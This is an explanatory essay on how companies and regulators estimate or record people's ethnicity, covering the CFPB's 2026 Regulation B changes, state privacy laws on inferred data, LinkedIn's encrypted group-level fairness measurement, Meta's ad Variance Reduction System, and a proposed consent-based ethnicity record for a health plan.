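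On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims. The CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, then rewrote its credit rule, Regulation B. Since 1977 the rule had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The new version, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. By then it had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

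Regulation B is also one of the main reasons lenders estimate ethnicity, because it generally forbids them to ask about it for most loans other than mortgages. Mortgage lenders must ask, and if an applicant who applies in person declines to answer, the loan officer has to record an ethnicity based on the applicant's appearance or surname. A related rule was due to bring in more data on small-business loans, but the CFPB narrowed it, effective June 30, 2026, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*.

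The change will probably reduce demand for BISG among lenders. An examiner who wants direct evidence of intent looks for an email or a written policy, not an estimate of how many rejected applicants were Hispanic. Some lenders may now prefer not to produce such an estimate, because plaintiffs could use it against them in a private lawsuit.

BISG still has other users. Health plans, for which Elliott and colleagues developed it, want it for a different purpose. The main federal employment law still provides for disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Mondaq's *New York State and City Legislative Update* reports that New York State wrote such claims into its own employment law in December 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is also unclear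 whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the credit law.

Supporters of the retreat argue that liability for unequal outcomes pushes businesses to count people by race and adjust their decisions until the numbers match. That can happen, and it would mean treating applicants as members of groups. But the retreat is especially ill-suited to AI systems, because a model trained on past loans can put Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. There is then no evidence of intent to find, and comparing outcomes may be the only way to notice the disadvantage.

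### What state privacy laws add

Most protection for inferred labels comes from state law. California's privacy act counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see such inferences, even when the business drew them from public records. Guadalupe could therefore ask a Californian retailer whether it has labeled her as Hispanic.

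Colorado's rules call conclusions about ethnic origin and similar matters "sensitive data inferences." A business needs consent to make them unless its purpose would be obvious to the customer, it deletes the inference within 24 hours, and it shares it with nobody. Maryland, whose law took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of data revealing ethnic origin. The EU's court has decided whether a guess "reveals" someone's origin, but the answer is less clear in most American states.

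These laws also have large gaps. Many exempt banks, or the data banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so a lender's BISG estimates may not be covered. The laws also don't clearly cover a chatbot's unstated assumptions. California's definition depends on a profile, and a shift in a model's internal activity during one conversation may not count as one.

### Finding discrimination and making it easier

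A list showing who is Hispanic lets an auditor check whether a company treats Hispanics worse, but it would also help the company discriminate against them. No rule can fully separate the two uses, because both rely on the same data.

A case in Maricopa County, Arizona, shows that officials can discriminate without recording ethnicity, and that ethnicity data can help prove they did. In 2013 a federal judge found that sheriff's deputies had unlawfully used Latino ancestry as a factor in stopping drivers. The sheriff's office had not recorded drivers' ethnicity, so an expert for the drivers used Census Bureau data to estimate it from the surnames deputies had looked up. The expert found that deputies were more likely to look up Hispanic names on the days of the disputed patrols. The judge later ordered deputies to record the perceived ethnicity of everyone they stopped.

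Much other targeting also works without ethnicity data. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that had barred immigration agents around Los Angeles from stopping people based solely on their apparent ethnicity, their Spanish or accented English, their location and their type of work. Agents can see or hear all of these. In December 2023 the Justice Department and the CFPB sued Colony Ridge, a Texas land developer, alleging that it had used Spanish-language advertising to draw Hispanic buyers into loans they could not repay. Advertisers can reach Hispanics by choosing a language, just as Facebook's customers could still reach them through a list of similar people after the affinity labels were gone. Deleting ethnicity data therefore hinders auditors more than it hinders anyone who wants to target Hispanics.

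The case against collecting identity data is that the records outlast the purposes for which people supplied them. In July 2025, the Associated Press reported that the federal health agency had agreed to give immigration officers access to Medicaid enrollees' personal data, including the addresses, race and ethnicity they had supplied to get health insurance. The next month a federal judge restricted the sharing in states that had sued. Title 13 forbids such sharing of census answers, but it doesn't protect answers on Medicaid forms.

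A file with names, addresses and ethnicity lets a government find people who have never done anything to attract its attention, even years later under a different administration, whereas an agent on a street can stop only the people who pass. The harm can be severe and permanent, as it was for Japanese Americans. An audit's benefits depend on someone acting on the result, so weaker enforcement makes the risk of keeping the data harder to justify. New York doesn't require employers to act on audit results, and federal credit regulators no longer look at outcomes.

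Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of record. An auditor needs to know how outcomes differ between groups, and can usually work that out and then discard the names. Someone who wants to find Hispanics needs names or addresses kept with the ethnicity data. A permanent ethnicity field in a customer file is therefore the worst arrangement, because it adds little to an audit and gives a later user the means to find people. A ban on guessing, like New York's, doesn't cover answers a company already holds, so rules on reuse and deletion matter more. Article 4a imposes both on European bias checks. In the United States, a company that asks customers their ethnicity for an audit may often keep the answers indefinitely.

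## Ways to handle identity without guessing it for each user

A company that wants to know how its software treats Hispanic users can ask users how they identify or estimate figures for whole groups. If it only wants to give each user a good answer, it may not need to label anyone.

### Asking, and the many people who don't answer

A company that asks users about their identity has more freedom than a federal agency. It can let them choose several groups, describe themselves in their own words, select an option not to answer, and change their answers at any time. If it needs to compare Black and White Hispanics, it has good reason to ask about origin and race separately, because most Hispanics mark only "Hispanic" on a combined list.

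Two federal rules are worth copying. The Office of Management and Budget treats a single selection as a complete answer, so a form should not press someone who marks only Hispanic to add a race. It also exempts agencies from collecting detailed origins, such as Salvadoran, when the detail isn't worth the burden or the risk to privacy. An employer with two Salvadoran workers could decide not to collect that detail either, since any figure for the group would describe two identifiable people.

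The main weakness of voluntary questions is that few people answer them. LinkedIn invites its American members to state their race or ethnicity in an optional survey. LinkedIn's researchers reported in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) that about 6 percent had done so. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) still put the figure at about 6 percent two years later.

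The members who answer the survey are not typical. In a LinkedIn analysis, 34.6 percent of White respondents and 33.4 percent of Black respondents held senior jobs. Osoba and colleagues estimated shares of 23.3 and 21.9 percent for a random sample of American members. They attribute the lower shares to the different populations, which suggests that senior people are much more likely to take the survey.

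An invented example shows how this can hide a disparity. Suppose a job site has 10,000 Hispanic members, 2,000 in senior posts and 8,000 in junior ones. It finds a suitable job for 60 percent of the senior members and 40 percent of the junior ones, or 44 percent overall. If 12 percent of the senior members answer the identity survey but only 4 percent of the junior ones do, the success rate among Hispanic respondents is 48.6 percent. If the site succeeds for 48 percent of everyone else, and their respondents are typical, the audit misses a real gap of 4 points. Having ten times as many members would not correct the error if the response rates stayed the same.

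LinkedIn tried to correct for this by giving more weight to respondents who resembled the people who hadn't answered. The corrected figures got the direction of the bias right but not its size, and the company would have had to redo the correction for each AI system it tested. It also considered guessing members' groups from the affiliations they expressed on the site, but rejected the idea because it did not want to assign anyone a race and because belonging to a group's association is unreliable evidence of belonging to the group.

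### How LinkedIn estimates for groups

LinkedIn instead built a system that combines the survey answers with BISG estimates and releases only group averages. Members can opt out in their privacy settings. Two teams take part. The fairness team has the information about race and ethnicity, and the product team has the results of the AI system under test. The calculation works like this:

1. The fairness team stores each survey answer as one of six groups and randomly changes about 5 percent of the answers to another group. Anyone who later works out a member's entry can't be certain that it is what the member reported.
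2. The team adds BISG probabilities based on surnames and ZIP codes. It slightly lowers any probability above 82.5 percent, because a value of 100 percent would reveal who had taken the survey.
3. Each team encrypts its table, and the fairness team deletes its readable copy. Each then adds a second layer of encryption to the other's member numbers. The two layers produce the same code in either order, so the fairness team can match the records without reading the member numbers. It then deletes the codes.
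4. The fairness team multiplies each member's result by that member's probability and adds up the products. The results stay encrypted throughout, using a method that allows addition and multiplication on numbers the team can't read.
5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get the averages.

The average for a group is:

group average = sum of (probability × result) ÷ sum of probabilities

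For example, if three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being Hispanic, and the system served the first and third well but not the second, the estimated success rate for Hispanic members is (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 1.5, or 67 percent.

The random changes in the first step are weak protection by themselves, since about 95 percent of the answers stay the same. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on encryption, the deletion of individual records and a rule that the company must approve each new measurement. These measures stop LinkedIn's staff from building a lasting file of members' ethnicities, but anyone who knows a member's surname and ZIP code can still run BISG.

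The six groups are also mutually exclusive. A member who tells LinkedIn that she is Hispanic and Black can be counted in only one, so the calculation discards part of her answer.

### What LinkedIn's measurements can detect

By June 2026 LinkedIn was using the system in production, and it has published results for two rankings. The first ranks members, and the test checks, for each pair of neighbours, whether the lower-ranked member turned out to be the better match. That would suggest that LinkedIn had ranked the other too high because of their group. Six groups make 15 pairings, too many for the data, so LinkedIn merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one "historically marginalized" group. It found no significant sign of unfair treatment in the top six ranks.

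Merging the groups happens to suit Afro-Latinos, who belong to both. BISG gives the Black Dominican named Garcia in Washington, D.C., a 90 percent probability of being Hispanic and a 2 percent probability of being Black, which add up to a 92 percent probability of being in the merged group. But if a system ranked Hispanic members too high and Black members too low, the errors would offset each other and the merged figure would not show them.

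The second ranking recommends items to members. LinkedIn compared its quality for all six groups and found no significant differences. However, every group's score was less than 80 percent of the full test population's score, which suggests that the sample was unusual. LinkedIn had left out members abroad, for whom BISG doesn't work, and residents of certain states because of those states' privacy laws.

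Neither result is strong evidence of equal treatment. Members whose group is uncertain count partly towards every group, which pulls the groups' averages together. LinkedIn's test finds a disparity only when the groups' margins of error don't overlap, and the smallest groups have the widest margins. Those margins account for sampling error but not for mistakes in BISG. In the seniority estimates, 21.1 percent of Hispanic members and 23.3 percent of White members held senior jobs. If the main error is that the averages are pulled together, the real gap is larger.

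### How Meta balances housing ads

LinkedIn uses its estimates to measure what a system does, while Meta uses its own to change who sees an ad. After Facebook removed the options for excluding Hispanic users, its software could still show a housing ad mostly to one group because it predicted that those people were more likely to click. The government sued Meta in June 2022 and settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

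The system compares the people who could have seen an ad, given the advertiser's choices, with the people who did. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built it. As people view an ad, the system collects their surnames and ZIP codes in batches, uses BISG to estimate how many are Black, Hispanic, White or other, and adds random noise to the counts. Guidehouse, the settlement's outside reviewer, reports in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta keeps no race or ethnicity in its user database.

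Suppose the eligible audience is 20 percent Hispanic, 15 percent Black, 55 percent White and 10 percent other, but the ad's views are 10 percent Hispanic, 15 percent Black, 67 percent White and 8 percent other. The differences are 10, 0, 12 and 2 points. Half their sum, 12 points, is the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the audience. To reduce this imbalance, Meta's software raises or lowers the ad's bid in the automatic auction that decides which ad a person sees next.

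The bidding software receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the direction of the ad's imbalance, but not the viewer's race. It can correct a shortage of Hispanic viewers only if something in that summary correlates with being Hispanic. So the software probably distinguishes roughly between Hispanic and other viewers, even though Meta stores no label.

Meta's two-week trial cut the number of ads with a racial imbalance above 10 points by 54 percent. From May to August 2024, 83.8 percent of housing ads with at least 300 views were within 10 points, above the agreed target of 80.1 percent. Guidehouse confirmed these figures from totals Meta supplied.

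An ad can meet a 10-point limit without reaching anyone in a small group. If Hispanics make up 8 percent of an ad's eligible audience and White viewers are shown the ad instead of them, the imbalance is 8 points. The ad would fail the stricter 5-point test, but Meta had to meet that for only 56.8 percent of ads.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In each of 18 pairs that tested race, the imbalance was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it. These tests compared only Black and White users, so they don't show how well the system works for Hispanics.

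However, across all 36 pairs, including those that tested gender, ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In several cases, both groups saw the ad less. Meta also voluntarily applies the system to job and credit ads, but when Imana and colleagues declared a hair product ad under those categories, the imbalance stayed above 10 points. They got better results by splitting an ad's budget between groups, which suggests that Meta's design, rather than fairness itself, caused the lost reach.

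The settlement also counts views instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by gender.

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest compliance report listed there covers the summer of 2024.

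### Good enough for a total, wrong for a person

Badrinarayanan and colleagues give a mock example of someone named Washington in ZIP code 00603, which is in Puerto Rico. BISG puts the chance that this person is Hispanic at 90.5 percent, because nearly everyone there is. For a thousand such residents, the estimate of 905 Hispanics may be very close. But a non-Hispanic Black woman named Washington who has just moved there from Chicago would get the same 90.5 percent, and a company that labels her Hispanic would be wrong about her even if it labels her neighbours correctly.

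Errors in guessed identities can cancel out in a total, as with the census's imputed answers, but a health plan that guesses wrong about one member sends her the wrong letter. An auditor with a million old records can't ask each person about their identity, but a company writing to one customer usually can.

Meta's system loses some of this advantage because it assigns people to groups using a 50 percent threshold instead of adding up probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues have shown how such hard labels distort comparisons. Guidehouse found that Meta's results are sensitive to the threshold but accepted it as common practice.

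The random noise likewise affects the result for a single ad more than the total. Guidehouse had Meta process the same artificial ads 30 times. The share of ads within the 10-point limit ranged only from 78.4 to 78.8 percent, but the measured imbalance of one ad ranged from 3.1 to 14.1 points, so it could pass or fail by chance.

### Leaving identity unlabelled

A chatbot can often help users without knowing or estimating their ethnicity. It can use what a user has already said when that is relevant, and otherwise ask for what it needs to know, which is seldom ethnicity. If Guadalupe Hernández wants help with a college essay, the chatbot can ask which experiences matter to her. If a user needs a letter for his landlord, it can ask which language to write it in. If a student is looking for scholarships, it can include those for Hispanic students in the list, along with the eligibility rules,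 and let her decide which ones apply.

Asking also has drawbacks. A chatbot that asks people about their background before recommending a film is tiresome and slightly alarming. A chatbot should ask only when the answer would change its reply and covering the main possibilities would make the reply too long.

Developers' published rules support parts of this approach. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to classify individuals by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. A retailer that used a model to pick out the Hispanic names on its customer list would seem to break that rule. But the rule covers what customers do with the model, not what the model should assume about its user. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is more relevant because it calls for the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption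 against the burden of a question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns against making assumptions about a user's age from inconclusive evidence. A surname is similarly inconclusive evidence of ethnicity.

This design has two weaknesses. A model can still respond to a user's name or phrasing without being told to. And a company that doesn't label its users' ethnicity can't compare results for its actual Hispanic and non-Hispanic users. It can partly compensate by sending the same request under different names, as OpenAI's researchers did, or by running a separate audit with volunteers who report their own ethnicity.

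### A record for one user

Sometimes an organisation does need to keep an individual record. Suppose a health plan in Washington, D.C., checks each year whether its members get equal care. One member, Marcos Williams, is a Black Panamanian who has never told the plan his ethnicity. The plan estimates it in February and sends him a notice with a link to the record, which he corrects in May.

| Field | Estimate | After his correction | Census practice it borrows |
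|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Black, White, Hispanic | Hispanic, Black; "Panamanian" | Several answers allowed, with a line for writing in |
| Source | Inferred from surname and address | Stated by the member | Agencies distinguish self-report from other sources |
| Date | February 10, 2026 | May 4, 2026 | The census asks again every ten years |
| Probability | 81%, 14%, 0.9% | None | Imputation of missing answers |
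| Permitted use | Totals in the 2026 audit, then delete | Totals in yearly audits | Title 13 limits answers to statistics |

The values field has to hold more than one entry, or his correction would force him to give up one of his two identities. The field also keeps "Panamanian" as he wrote it, so if the plan later changes its categories, the plan can reclassify his original words instead of working from an old code.

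The source field can be "stated," "matched," "observed" or "inferred." A "stated" entry also needs to record who made the statement, since a parent or spouse may fill in the form. SPD 15 requires agencies to describe their methods for a whole survey, but here the source is recorded for each person, so the plan can report how many of the Hispanic members in its audit identified themselves as Hispanic.

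The plan should record the wording of the question along with the date. Then, if Marcos marks only Hispanic on a new form in 2029, it can check whether the form changed too. The later answer replaces the earlier one in current records, and nobody at the plan has to decide which was true.

When the Census Bureau fills in a blank, it gives the person a definite race, whereas this record keeps the uncertainty in a probability field. After the correction, that field should be empty rather than read 100 percent. His statement is an answer to a question, so the plan has no reason to average it with the estimate or let a new estimate overwrite it.

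His correction changes how the audit counts him. In February he counted as 0.81 of a Black member and 0.009 of a Hispanic member. In May he counts fully in both the Black and Hispanic rows, and in a separate row for members who are both. The plan must also send the correction to any other system that copied the February entry.

The permitted-use field most needs enforcement, because an "audit only" note won't stop a marketing department that has access to the file. The plan can keep the record in a separate system that releases only totals. It could also follow LinkedIn and not store the February estimate, but then Marcos would have had nothing to look up and correct.

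If he deletes his answer next year, the plan should record that he declined and list no ethnicity. The Census Bureau would fill in the blank, but a health plan that did so would be guessing about someone who had asked it not to. The plan should leave him out of the estimates and report how many members it left out.

The plan's chatbot can't access the record because conversation isn't a permitted use. If Marcos writes that he grew up in Panama and would like a doctor who speaks Spanish, the chatbot can search for one without adding anything to his file.
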